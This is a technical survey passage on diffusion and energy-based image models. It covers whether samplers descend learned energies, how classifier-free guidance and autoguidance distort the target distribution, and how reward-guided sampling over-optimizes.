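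A network trained to predict the vector from the clean image to x has no such trouble. The right answer has length r, which goes smoothly to zero. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues reconcile the two by showing that the ideal output contains the marginal energy's gradient multiplied by a gain, a positive number that depends on x. In this setting, the gain is the average of σ² over the noise levels that could have produced x. For the single image it is r²/(n − 3), so

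gain × gradient = r · (n − 1)/(n − 3)

The gain shrinks fast enough to cancel the infinite slope, and at n = 3,072 the result exceeds r by only 0.07%. The difference comes from a correction term that provably vanishes close to the data and, in high dimensions, wherever the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. When noising also shrinks the image, as in equilibrium matching, there is an additional drift proportional to x.

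Querol and colleagues remove the discrepancy when noising only adds noise. If we weight each noise level's density by σ² before averaging, the ideal output exactly equals the same gain times the gradient of the new energy, for any data and any dimension. In the example, the energy becomes (n − 3)·log r and the product is exactly r.

The cancellation depends on what the network predicts. If it predicts the noise ε, the sampler divides by a noise level that approaches zero, which magnifies any error in the implied noise level. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results by Sun and colleagues for networks that don't receive the noise level, in which a noise-predicting model scored 40.90 and a flow model scored 2.61.

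The marginal energy is limited as an objective because, for a finite training set, it is minus infinity at every training image. It gives the sampler a direction toward the data but, like Permenter and Yuan's squared distance, can't rank the images the sampler might reach.

### Descent without a gradient field

If a network doesn't receive the noise level, its ideal output for a noisy input x is an average of the ideal outputs for each noise level, weighted by how probable that level is given x. Querol and colleagues show that each of these outputs, taken alone, is the gradient of a scalar function. But because the weights change with x, the average of the outputs need not be a gradient.

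In one of their examples, the data set is the single point (1, 0), training uses only γ = ¼ and γ = ½, and c is 4 at both. The ideal update points straight at (1, 0) from everywhere. Its length is 16/3 times the distance to (1, 0) where γ is certain to be ¼, 8 times the distance where γ is certain to be ½, and something in between elsewhere. Points with γ = ¼ cluster around (¼, 0) and points with γ = ½ around (½, 0), so the update can have different lengths at two places equally far from (1, 0). A loop can therefore go toward (1, 0) where the updates are long, around it at a constant distance, away from it where they are short, and back around it to the start. The two arcs contribute nothing to the integral of the update around the loop, because the update is perpendicular to the path there. The two straight parts don't cancel, so the integral is not zero. A gradient's integral around any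 loop is zero, so no energy has this update as its gradient.

But every arrow leads directly to (1, 0), and following them lowers the squared distance to that point without interruption. The field therefore descends an energy without being its gradient. In general, suppose that

G(x) = m(x)·∇E(x), with m(x) > 0

A very small step then changes E by −η·m·‖∇E‖², which is never positive. The sampler follows the same curve as ordinary gradient descent on E and differs only in its speed, which varies from place to place. Querol and colleagues state that an asymmetric Jacobian rules out the field being the gradient of an energy, but not the field descending one. The loop and Jacobian tests therefore can't refute the optimization reading on their own.

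This freedom makes the energy less definite. Replacing E by 2E and halving m leaves G unchanged, as does any other smooth increasing rescaling of E with a matching change in m. The field can therefore determine at most the order of the energies, not the size of the differences between them, so E cannot be interpreted as −log p without more information.

The size of the asymmetry for images is unknown. Querol and colleagues computed the asymmetry at a single point for two-dimensional Gaussian data with variances 0.1 and 3. The result, converted to Tan and colleagues' R, is 4% when c = 1 − γ and 7% with Wang and Du's default c.

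Conformal equilibrium matching builds the product form into a network. One part outputs an energy, and a small extra part outputs the gain m. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance. The two ImageNet models divide the compressed image into patches of different sizes.

| Field | ImageNet, coarse patches | ImageNet, fine patches | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 59.00 | 33.22 | 3.85 |
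| Gradient of an energy | 60.18 | 44.93 | 8.20 |
| Gain times gradient | 46.07 | 34.69 | 5.32 |

Querol and colleagues attribute the weakness of the middle row to the missing rotation. Their proof that a pure gradient cannot fit the ideal field exactly holds wherever the asymmetry is nonzero, but their experiments suggest that this matters little for image quality. With a smaller step size, the pure gradient scored 51.24 with coarse patches, well ahead of the unconstrained field, whose score changed by only 2.3 over the main range of step sizes. With fine patches it scored 33.93, slightly ahead of the product form. A field without rotation can evidently generate images about as well as the others with a well-tuned step size.

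Over the same range of step sizes, the pure gradient's score varied by 43.6 with coarse patches and 51.1 with fine ones, while the product form's varied by 1.8 and 0.8. Tolerance to step size is therefore poor evidence that a model descends an energy, since the only field that is exactly a gradient lacks that tolerance.

### Past the real images

The pure gradient is sensitive to step size because it doesn't vanish at real images. Querol and colleagues added less and less noise to real photographs and measured the length of the field per dimension. When only a thousandth of the mixture was noise, the length was 0.22 for the unconstrained field, 0.18 for the product form and 1.44 for the pure gradient. A sampler that follows the pure gradient keeps moving when it reaches realistic images, and more steps make its images worse.

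The energy in the product form also slopes where sampling ends. During sampling, the gain m fell from about 1.5 to 0.015, while the gradient of the energy rose from about 2.6 to 4.5 per dimension and stayed there. The sampler slows because the gain shrinks. Since m is positive, the field can be zero only where the gradient is zero, so the real images are not minima of this energy or even flat points on it.

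To see what happens at lower energies, Querol and colleagues sampled from the trained model using the energy gradient alone. The Fréchet inception distance rose from 46.1 to 149.3 and the images became oversaturated. Even with the gain, the energy eventually fell below the median for real images. Karczewski and colleagues got their high-density cartoons from a different kind of model, but Querol and colleagues' sampler also produces good images only if it stops well before the energy minimum.

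Querol and colleagues point out that removing the gain also removes the gradual reduction in step size. The test therefore can't show whether the gain improved the energy during training or only slows the sampler afterward. Each of their results also comes from a single training run. Neither limitation affects the finding that some images have lower energy than the real images and that these lower-energy images look worse.

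If low energy marked realistic images, familiar images should at least have lower energy than unfamiliar ones. Wang and Du tested this with an energy model for CIFAR-10. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image has a higher energy than a random CIFAR-10 image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their model scored 0.55 on photographs of house numbers, 0.49 on textures and 1.00 on constant images, for an average of 0.68. Nearly all of the advantage over chance comes from the constant images.

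Querol and colleagues could not reproduce that perfect score, and they note that Wang and Du don't specify how they made the constant images. Their own energies scored between 0.29 and 0.32 on constant images, so these images usually had lower energy than real photographs. Averaged over the same three sets, the energies scored 0.48 to 0.50. The gain scored higher, at 0.85 in one architecture and 0.65 in another. It behaves like an estimate of how noisy an image is, so this estimate seems to distinguish unfamiliar images better than the energy does.

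### Energy matching

Equilibrium matching adds no noise during sampling, so the variety in its images comes entirely from the starting point. *Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) also learns one fixed energy V(x). Far from the data, its sampler follows −∇V without noise. Near the data, it switches to Langevin dynamics, which adds noise at a fixed temperature T and has a long-run density proportional to exp(−V/T). Jordan and colleagues analyzed this second setting using an objective over whole distributions that includes entropy. Individual samples do not settle at the minimum of V.

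Training also has two phases. In the first, the program pairs noise samples with images to minimize the total squared distance within a batch, and trains −∇V to point along the straight line between each pair. Gower (2026) explains in *POTENTIALEP* that random pairing would send many lines through the same place in different directions, and their average direction might change over time or rotate. A fixed gradient field can't reproduce either behavior, and careful pairing reduces both. The second phase adds a contrastive loss, which lowers V at real images and raises it at images the model generates.

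On CIFAR-10, Balcerak and colleagues' model had a Fréchet inception distance of 3.34, against 8.61 for the best earlier single-energy model in their comparison. Wang and Du report 3.32 for equilibrium matching on the same data. Balcerak and colleagues' model has an explicit energy, V, and its sampler follows the gradient of V, so by these two standards it is the strongest candidate for a model that descends a learned energy. But V is an energy for sampling at temperature T, and setting the temperature to zero would turn off the part of the procedure that spreads samples over the data.

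### Energies that mark correct answers

A minimum is more useful when a problem has a correct answer. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) introduces IRED, a system trained to solve such problems by minimizing a learned energy. Its network takes a problem and a candidate answer y and outputs an energy. For Sudoku, the problem is the partly filled board and y is a completed board. The network learns from solved examples without being given the rules.

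Like a diffusion model, IRED has a series of landscapes, ten in this case, from smooth to sharp. The first part of its loss is the usual denoising loss, which trains the gradient of the energy to predict the noise added to a correct answer. This determines the slope near correct answers but doesn't guarantee that they have the lowest energy overall. A second, contrastive part therefore compares the correct answer with a corrupted one at the same noise level:

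−log [ e^(−E_correct) / (e^(−E_correct) + e^(−E_wrong)) ]

This is small when the correct answer has much lower energy. To solve a problem, the program starts from random noise and takes several gradient steps on the smoothest landscape, then continues on the next one from where it stopped. After each step, it keeps the new candidate only if its energy is lower than the previous one's. Ordinary diffusion sampling has no such check.

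Du and colleagues tested IRED on problems like those in training and on harder ones. The harder Sudoku boards had 17 to 34 given numbers, compared with 31 to 42 in training. In the graph problems, IRED had to identify which nodes a path connects, or which first move shortens the route to a goal. The harder graphs had more nodes.

| Task | IRED, standard | IRED, harder | Diffusion, standard | Diffusion, harder |
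|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.4% | 62.1% | 66.1% | 10.3% |
| Connectivity | 99.1% | 93.8% | 61.6% | 61.3% |
| Shortest path | 92.6% | 91.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% |

A recurrent network built for relational problems scored 99.8% on standard Sudoku, slightly better than IRED, but solved only 28.6% of the harder boards. On matrix problems, IRED's advantage over diffusion depended on the task. When adding matrices with larger entries than those in training, IRED had a mean squared error of 0.0020, compared with 0.5931 for diffusion. When inverting numerically difficult matrices, IRED's error was 0.2063 and diffusion's was 0.2132. The margin was also small for filling in missing entries.

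Minimization accounts for only part of IRED's advantage over the diffusion model, because the systems also differ in other ways. Du and colleagues isolate its effect on the harder Sudoku boards by changing one component at a time. With noisy steps like those of the reverse SDE, IRED's energy network solved 35.0% of the boards, compared with 10.3% for the diffusion model. Replacing these steps with gradient descent raised the figure to 45.1%, taking several steps on each landscape raised it to 59.7%, and adding the contrastive loss raised it to 62.1%. On the shortest-path task, switching to gradient descent alone did not improve results, but extra steps and the contrastive loss both did.

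More computation helped most on hard problems. As the number of steps per landscape increased, accuracy rose substantially on the harder Sudoku boards but only modestly on the standard ones. For the matrix inverse, going from 10 steps to 40 reduced the error on harder problems by about 2%, from 0.2110 to 0.2063, and barely changed it on standard ones. By contrast, an image model whose field is the gradient of an energy produces worse pictures with extra steps.

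The difference comes from what the energy represents. An energy fitted to imitate data reflects how often each answer appears in that data. Suppose a puzzle has two valid solutions and the training examples show one of them nine times as often. As with the unequal two-point data, an imitative energy should give the rarer solution a higher value, although it is just as correct. An energy that marks correct answers should give both solutions the same value and every invalid board a higher one. When each problem has exactly one solution, as a proper Sudoku does, the two kinds of energy have the same minimum. A perfect sampler and a perfect minimizer would then return the same board, and minimizing is a sensible way to reduce the errors of an imperfect sampler.

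The contrastive losses also differ. In energy matching, the loss lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's own samples, and these effects cancel once the samples match the data. IRED instead contrasts correct answers with corrupted ones. Its contrastive loss keeps falling as the energy gap between them widens, and only the denoising loss limits the gap.

An imitative energy may be accurate even if it is lower for a blank picture than for a photograph, because blank pictures can have a higher density. But IRED's energy is wrong if it is lower for an invalid Sudoku board than for the solution. In some of IRED's failures, Du and colleagues found that the network had assigned a partly correct board a lower energy than the solution. On such a puzzle, a better minimizer would only return the wrong board more reliably.

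## Does guidance give the sampler an objective?

Users of image generators usually want a particular kind of picture, such as a dog or the scene in a written prompt. A denoiser can take the label or prompt c as an extra input and learn the conditional score, the gradient of log p(x | c; σ). But Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that sampling with this score alone tends to give incoherent images that don't match the prompt. Guidance strengthens the influence of c by adding a term to the score at every step. In an example from the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), guidance improved an ImageNet model's Fréchet inception distance from 9.62 to 2.27.

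Guidance adds a term that, unlike the data's energy, represents a person's request. If the sampler then produced whatever best fits that request, guidance would have given it an objective.

### Two forms of guidance

Bayes' rule relates the conditional density to the unconditional one:

p(x | c; σ) = p(x; σ) · p(c | x; σ) / p(c)

The factor p(c | x; σ) is the probability that a noisy image x came from class c. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x removes p(c), which doesn't depend on x:

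∇ log p(x | c; σ) = ∇ log p(x; σ) + ∇ log p(c | x; σ)

Classifier guidance uses the right-hand side. An unconditional diffusion model supplies the first term, and a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, supplies the second. The sampler multiplies the second term by a guidance weight γ. At γ = 1, the sum is the exact conditional score, but practitioners usually get better pictures with a larger weight. *Guidance Without Labels* (Ducotterd, El Rawas and Unser, 2026) derives the corresponding identity for flow models. It also points out that only one coefficient generates the intended conditional distribution, whereas most guidance uses a weight chosen by hand.

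Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They trained one network on both tasks, replacing the label with a blank token when they wanted the unconditional score. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two scores is the gradient of an implicit classifier. Writing s(x | c) for the conditional score and s(x) for the unconditional one, the guided score is

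s(x) + γ·(s(x | c) − s(x)) = γ·s(x | c) − (γ − 1)·s(x)

Each step now evaluates the network twice, once with the label and once without. Some papers define the weight as γ − 1, so their weights are lower by one.

### The sharpened density

At each noise level, the guided score is the gradient of the logarithm of

p(x | c; σ)^γ · p(x; σ)^(1 − γ), which is proportional to p(x; σ) · p(c | x; σ)^γ

For γ above 1, this density favors points that the classifier confidently assigns to c. Its zero-noise version, which we can call the sharpened density, is a reward-tilted distribution with log p(c | x) as the reward and 1/γ as the temperature. If guided sampling produced this distribution, guidance would have a well-defined target, and many papers describe guidance this way. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), for example, treats classifier-free guidance as approximately sampling from a sharpened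 distribution.

Sampling from the sharpened density requires the score of that density after noise is added to it. Guidance instead combines two densities that already contain noise, so it sharpens after adding noise rather than before, which gives a different result.

Bradley and Nakkiran work through a case with an exact solution. Suppose that the wanted samples follow N(0, 1), that all samples together follow N(0, 2), and that γ = 3. For Gaussians with mean 0, sharpening combines the reciprocals of the variances:

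1/variance = γ/(conditional variance) − (γ − 1)/(unconditional variance)

Without noise, the sharpened density has an inverse variance of 3/1 − 2/2 = 2, so its variance is 0.5. Adding noise at σ = 1 should raise the variance to 1.5. If we instead add the noise before sharpening, the two original variances become 2 and 3, and the sharpened density has a variance of 1.2. The guided score at σ = 1 is the score of this narrower density, so it pulls samples toward 0 with 25% too much force.

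The probability flow ODE and the reverse SDE respond differently to the error. Under the guided ODE, x shrinks in proportion to (1 + σ²)^1.5/(2 + σ²). A sample that starts at x = 20.1 and σ = 10 ends at 1.0, compared with 2.0 without guidance. From a very high noise level, the final variance is 0.25 under the ODE and 0.39 under the reverse SDE, because the SDE's fresh noise partly offsets the excess pull. The table also gives the variances for two other weights, from Bradley and Nakkiran's formulas.

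| γ | Sharpened density | Reverse SDE | Probability flow ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.011 |

Both scores are exact here, so the results contain no network error. Langevin dynamics with the guided score at zero noise would reach the sharpened density, which has variance 0.5. The same guidance rule therefore gives three different distributions, depending on the sampler, and does not by itself determine which one is the target. The problem also occurs without Gaussian noise. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that guided samples from models that hide and restore discrete symbols deviate from the sharpened distribution at every positive weight.

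### Denoising and sharpening in turns

An unguided reverse SDE step is the sum of an ODE step and a Langevin step. Bradley and Nakkiran show that guidance changes only the Langevin part. Writing s_γ for the guided score with weight γ, the reverse SDE's push splits into

v·s_γ = ½v·s(x | c) + ½v·s_(2γ−1)

The first half is an ordinary ODE step for the conditional density. The second half, together with the fresh noise, is a Langevin step on a sharpened density whose weight is 2γ − 1, so setting γ = 3 gives a weight of 5. Methods that alternate these steps are called predictor-corrector methods, because the ODE step predicts where the samples should be at the next noise level and the Langevin step corrects them.

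In the Gaussian example, Langevin dynamics with a weight of 5 would settle at a variance of 0.33 at zero noise, while the ODE half alone would lead to a variance of 1. The sampler ends at 0.39. At each noise level, the Langevin half has a definite target distribution and, in Jordan and colleagues' terms, lowers a free energy. But the noise level changes before the samples can reach that target, and the ODE half moves them toward a different distribution.

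As a check, Bradley and Nakkiran generated images with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, using either 200 guided SDE steps or 100 pairs of ODE and Langevin steps. The images looked similar. More Langevin steps at each noise level tended to improve quality, and with enough of them the images were sometimes good even without guidance.

Their theorem covers only the stochastic sampler, although the deterministic one is more common. They don't explain why the two samplers produce similar images in practice but clearly different results in the Gaussian example. In a small test with three clusters, the samplers' results became more similar as the clusters overlapped more, which may partly explain this.

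### Drift to the edge of a class

Guidance can change the samples even when the sharpened density stays the same. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) considers two classes that never overlap. Every clean point in the wanted class then has p(c | x) = 1, which stays 1 when raised to any power. A sampler that drew from the sharpened density would therefore return the same distribution for every positive γ. But the guided ODE concentrates its samples at the edge of the wanted class farthest from the other class. For two intervals on a line, the paper proves that this happens with a probability that approaches one as the guidance weight grows.

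The two-point data set shows how a sample gets there. Suppose that we want +1. The conditional denoiser always returns 1 and the unconditional one returns tanh(x/σ²), so the guided estimate is

γ − (γ − 1)·tanh(x/σ²)

At x = 0 and γ = 3, the estimate is 3, although no data lie beyond 1. A point that starts at x = 0 and σ = 10 overshoots to about 2.1 near σ = 2. As the noise falls, the class becomes obvious from x alone, so the two denoisers give the same estimate and the guidance term vanishes. Ordinary denoising then brings the point back to +1. If the wanted class were an interval instead of a single point, the sample would return from outside and stop near the outer edge.

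The drift therefore comes from the high noise levels, where the classes overlap and the classifier's gradient is nonzero. It cannot be a search for clean images with a higher class probability, because that probability is already at its maximum everywhere in the class. When the classes are overlapping Gaussians, they have no edge where the drift would stop. For N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), Chidambaram and colleagues prove that most samples end beyond √(γ − 1), which grows without limit as γ increases.

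The overshoot also takes samples through regions that training rarely covered. Chidambaram and colleagues construct an example in which, for any nonzero average error in the score, a large enough guidance weight leaves most samples outside the region the data occupies. Among the weights they tried on MNIST, γ = 4 produced the best-looking digits and was the largest at which samples moved toward the wanted class without overshooting and coming back.

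The same test did not work for ImageNet, where classes are harder to separate. The researchers instead measured how far the generated pixel values fell outside the valid range of 0 to 255. For tigers, the best images came at γ = 5, the largest tested weight at which every value stayed in range. Two other classes already had out-of-range values at γ = 5, and for basketballs the error did not rise steadily with γ. Choosing the largest weight that keeps every value in range is therefore a rough guide at best. But the measurement connects the theory to a visible fault, since clipping out-of-range values produces flat, extreme colors.

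### Guiding with a weaker model

Bradley and Nakkiran distinguish two possible reasons why guidance helps even if it misses its supposed target. People might prefer the distribution that perfect networks would produce under guidance to the real one, for instance because it contains fewer cluttered pictures. Or guidance might reduce the effect of errors in imperfect networks.

With perfect networks and small steps, a guidance weight of γ = 1 already reproduces the data, so no other weight could give a lower Fréchet inception distance. When a weight above 1 lowers the distance, it must be offsetting some error.

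*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* traces much of this benefit to a difference in quality between the two networks. The unconditional task is harder because the network has to cover every class at once. One ImageNet model had a distance of 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them. The unconditional density is therefore blurrier, so the difference between the two scores points toward the data as well as toward the class.

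Autoguidance keeps only the pull toward the data, because it gives the same label to the main network and to a weaker one that is smaller and less trained. The table compares the methods on that ImageNet model at 512×512 pixels, with each method at its best guidance weight.

| Method | Fréchet inception distance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 2.23 |
| Classifier-free guidance at some noise levels only | 1.68 |
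| Autoguidance | 1.34 |

Autoguidance also improves the unconditional model, lowering its distance from 11.67 to 3.86. Without labels, guidance has no class to favor, so the gain comes entirely from correcting errors.

Autoguidance could repair a deliberately corrupted model only when the guiding model had the same kind of damage. It brought no improvement when the researchers randomly disabled parts of one model and added extra noise to the other's input. They also report that they could not make a working guiding model by artificially degrading an ordinary trained model. *In-situ Autoguidance* nevertheless proposes making the guiding model this way, by randomly switching off parts of the main model.

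Autoguidance has the same formula as classifier-free guidance, but its extra term exists only because the networks are imperfect. Both networks receive the same label, so if they were perfect, their scores would be identical and the term would be zero. In classifier-free guidance, the scores would differ even with perfect networks, because only one is given the label. Only this remaining difference represents a preference for one kind of image over another.

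### Combining several models

A user may have several requirements at once, such as a horse, a beach and no sun. Adding the corresponding guidance terms gives

s(x) + Σ (s(x | cᵢ) − s(x)), summed over the conditions cᵢ

At zero noise, this is the score of a product of densities, and the energies add. Dai and Du explain that the product is the correct conditional density if the conditions are independent given the image. This holds, for example, when the image alone determines whether each condition is met. The product can then describe combinations of conditions that never appeared in training.

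Other combinations are harder. To get "not c", one can divide by a power of a density, but the result may not be a distribution. For example, dividing the density of N(0, 4) by the square root of the density of N(0, 1) gives a function that grows without limit away from 0. To get "either c₁ or c₂", one has to add the densities themselves, which the scores alone do not provide. In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* (2026), a sampler that combined the scores with constant weights produced an orange object for the request "red or yellow".

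Even for a plain product, reverse diffusion gives the wrong distribution, because the sum of two noisy scores is not the score of the noised product. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the trained models but changes the sampler to run several steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) at each noise level. MCMC methods, which include Langevin dynamics, sample from a fixed density by moving points around in it. With this sampler, the densities only need to change gradually between noise levels and end at the product, and they don't have to be noised versions of each other.

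Du and colleagues also trained networks that output an energy, so that the sampler could accept or reject each move by comparing energies. The table shows their results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which gives each point momentum so that it travels farther. The first row is the average log-probability of the samples under the true product of two simple two-dimensional densities. The next two rows are the share of images with every object in the requested place, and the last is the share that a classifier assigned to the requested ImageNet class.

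| Test | Reverse diffusion | MCMC with the score | MCMC with an energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in two dimensions | −6.47 | 2.40 | 2.72 |
| One object in place | 70.8% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| Five objects in place | 57.4% | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| ImageNet class | 18.6% | 89.9% | 94.6% |

The two-dimensional test is the best evidence that the sampler was the problem. Giving reverse diffusion as much computation as MCMC raised its result only to −2.92. The image tests are harder to interpret. With one object, the formula reduces to an ordinary conditional model, yet MCMC still helped a great deal. Accuracy also fell by more with MCMC than with reverse diffusion as the number of objects rose from one to five. The ImageNet test used the classifier's gradient with a weight of 1, where Bayes' rule makes the sum exact. In the one-object and ImageNet tests, MCMC must have corrected other errors, such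 as those of the learned scores or the classifier.

The better samplers can take five times as long as ordinary diffusion sampling, and the energy networks double the memory and computation. These methods also did not improve every measure. On ImageNet, the energy model with the highest class accuracy had a Fréchet inception distance of 30.52, almost the same as ordinary reverse diffusion at 30.46.

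### Strong guidance in current models

Loss of variety is the most consistent effect of a high guidance weight, and it persists in recent image generators. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.2 Klein at weights of 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 13, reusing the same starting noise at every weight. As the weight rose, the images for each prompt converged toward a single composition. Scenery often kept its varied framing and light, while most of the prompts that lost the most variety described scenes with several elements.

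Diversity can fall even without a high guidance weight. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that two measures of diversity fell as the weight on an older Stable Diffusion model rose from 3.5 to 7.5. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* describes a similar change in individual pictures. Classifier-free guidance turned an unusual palace into an idealized one, while autoguidance kept a wider range of layouts.

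Guidance also affects color saturation. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) tested three models at guidance weights from 3 to 23, with eight denoiser calls per image. Saturation rose steadily with the weight and approached or exceeded that of real images at the highest weights. The quality of Stable Diffusion XL's images also fell sharply. Eight calls is very few, so errors from large steps may have made these results worse. Video models also produce oversaturated colors, and *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) treats this as a case of guidance amplifying attributes that nobody requested.

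These effects depend on how the sampler applies guidance as well as how much. The schedule study varied the weight during sampling while keeping its average the same, which preserved more natural colors and textures at high weights. *CACFG* (2026) corrects the guided update for the curvature of the log-density. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction improved both quality and coverage of the data, with larger gains at higher weights, and kept saturation roughly constant. Oversaturated pictures are therefore probably not just the best match for the user's request, since changing the schedule at the same average weight made colors more natural.

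Guidance can also be trained into a network. Developers often train a new model to imitate a guided one in fewer steps, with the guidance weight as an input. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) points out that the new model inherits any distortion guidance caused.

### From a preference to an objective

At each step, guidance favors changes that make the noisy image look more like c. A person sets this preference by choosing c and γ. It applies to the intermediate noisy images, though the person cares about the finished picture.

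The control argument for the reverse SDE extends to guidance and shows how the two come apart. As before, each push u adds a penalty of ½v‖u‖², and the final point adds a penalty, which is now minus the logarithm of the sharpened density. With only these two penalties, the best policy would sample the sharpened density. The guided score is the best push only if every step also adds

½v·γ(γ − 1)·‖∇ log p(c | x; σ)‖²

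This third penalty is large where a small change in the noisy image would strongly affect its class, which is mostly near the boundary between classes. It reduces the variance in the Gaussian example from 0.5 to 0.39. It is also consistent with *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), which found in experiments that classifier guidance worked by pushing samples away from the classifier's decision boundary.

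The guided reverse SDE therefore optimizes an objective over the whole run, but that objective includes a penalty nobody chose, for passing through ambiguous noisy images. Raising γ to get a clearer dog also raises this penalty, roughly in proportion to γ². The ODE uses the same guided score but produces a different distribution, so this objective does not describe the ODE.

To give the sampler an objective for finished images, someone would have to specify a target density and use a sampler that reaches it regardless of the route. Long MCMC runs can do this. In *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models*, Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026) instead move many samples in parallel and weight each one to correct for the difference between the route taken and the route specified. With exact scores, such weights can cancel the third penalty. Wen and colleagues also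 correct for errors in the trained model, which requires an explicit energy. In the limit of many samples and small steps, their method follows the specified densities exactly. They tested it on Gaussian mixtures, systems of particles and small molecules, not photographs.

Even this target would be a distribution to sample from, and it would concentrate on the images with the highest p(c | x) only as the guidance weight γ grows without limit. If classes never overlap, p(c | x) is 1 for every image in class c, so a sampler that reached the target would return ordinary members of the class at any positive γ.

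## What goes wrong when a reward steers sampling?

Unlike a class label, a reward gives a picture a score. The reward usually comes from a second network, such as ImageReward, which predicts how much people will like a picture for a given prompt. Simpler rewards count the objects in a picture or measure how blue it is. Adding a reward gives the sampler an explicit objective for finished images, which ordinary sampling lacks.

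Steering strongly toward a reward often causes over-optimization, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls. A capable optimizer with a flawed objective would produce this pattern, but it also appears when the sampler steers by an inaccurate formula or when the gradient leads to images that the reward network misjudges. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to measure something besides the reward they used for steering.

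### The reward-tilted distribution

Let r(x0) be the reward of a finished sample and β a temperature. The reward-tilted distribution is the model's own distribution p, reweighted by the reward:

p(x0) · exp(r(x0)/β), rescaled to total one

A lower β gives the reward more influence. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, outline a short proof that this is the distribution q that maximizes

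(average reward under q) − β · (Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p)

The target therefore comes with an objective, but like the free energy, that objective grades whole distributions.

To sample from the target by reverse diffusion, we need its score at each noise level. The noisy version of the tilted density at x adds up p(x0)·exp(r(x0)/β) over all clean images x0, each multiplied by the density of x given x0. By Bayes' rule, this sum is p(x; σ) times the average of exp(r(x0)/β) over the clean images that could have produced x. Taking logarithms gives

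V(x, σ) = log E[exp(r(x0)/β) | x]

tilted score = s + ∇V, up to no further correction

The gradient of V is thus the exact steering term for both the reverse SDE and the probability flow ODE. When r/β = log p(c | x0), this term reduces to classifier guidance with a weight of 1.

V measures how promising a noisy image is, and it can be high even if only a few of the possible completions earn a large reward. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, point out that V obeys a recursion familiar from reinforcement learning, in which exp(V) at one noise level is the average of exp(V) at the next lower level, taken over the possible results of an ordinary denoising step. A sampler that already had V would not need to compare candidates, and neither would a sampler with the exact score.

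Computing V is the hard part. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite recent proofs by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi that exact reward tilting is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can be exact in every case, so practical methods approximate.

### Scoring the denoised estimate

The usual shortcut replaces V(x, σ) with r(D(x, σ))/β, the reward of the current denoised estimate. For an image model, as *RadAG* (2026) describes, the program must decode the estimate into a picture at every step, score it, and differentiate back through the reward network, the decoder and the whole generator. Jain and colleagues separate the shortcut into two replacements. The first replaces the logarithm of an average exponential with an average reward, and the second replaces the average reward of the possible images with the reward of their average.

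Suppose that the data follow N(0, 1) and that we multiply the density by exp(−(x − 3)²/2). Here β is 1, and the reward is highest at 3. The target is N(1.5, 0.5), a compromise between the data and the reward. With m = x/(1 + σ²) for the perfect denoised estimate, the two steering terms are

- exact: ∇V = (3 − m)/(1 + 2σ²)
- shortcut: (3 − m)/(1 + σ²)

The shortcut pushes in the right direction but too strongly, by a factor of 1 + σ²/(1 + σ²), which is 1.01 at σ = 0.1, 1.5 at σ = 1 and 1.99 at σ = 10. The exact term is weaker because the possible clean values are spread around m. Some of them already lie closer to 3, so there is less to gain from moving m. Because this spread is the same for every x and the reward is quadratic, scoring the average adds no error to the push, and the whole excess comes from dropping the exponential.

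The table shows where the samplers end when they start from very high noise and take small steps. The last column is the objective that the tilted distribution maximizes.

| Procedure | Distribution | Average reward | Divergence from data | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | N(0, 1) | −5.00 | 0 | −5.00 |
| Exact steering | N(1.5, 0.5) | −1.38 | 1.22 | −2.60 |
| Shortcut, reverse SDE | N(1.90, 0.43) | −0.83 | 1.93 | −2.76 |
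| Shortcut, ODE | N(2.17, 0.37) | −0.52 | 2.55 | −3.07 |

The shortcut produces samples with higher reward than exact steering but does worse on the objective. This is over-optimization, and it happens even with a perfect denoiser and an error-free reward.

Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the ODE result for Gaussian data of any dimension. They estimate V from one randomly drawn completion, which for a quadratic reward gives the same average push as the denoised estimate. Under their formulas, the samples bunch together far too quickly as the reward gets stronger. With a weight of exp(−2(x − 3)²), the target is N(2.4, 0.2), but the ODE ends at N(3.84, 0.02), with nearly every sample past the reward's peak at 3.

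A process that maximized this reward would not overshoot its peak. The overshoot happens because denoised estimates at high noise lie close to the average of the data. At σ = 1, an estimate of 3 requires x = 6, and from there the unsteered ODE would end at 4.24. The shortcut moves x outward to raise the reward of the current estimate, and ordinary denoising then leads to a sample farther out than that estimate. Later steps correct some of the overshoot, but not all of it.

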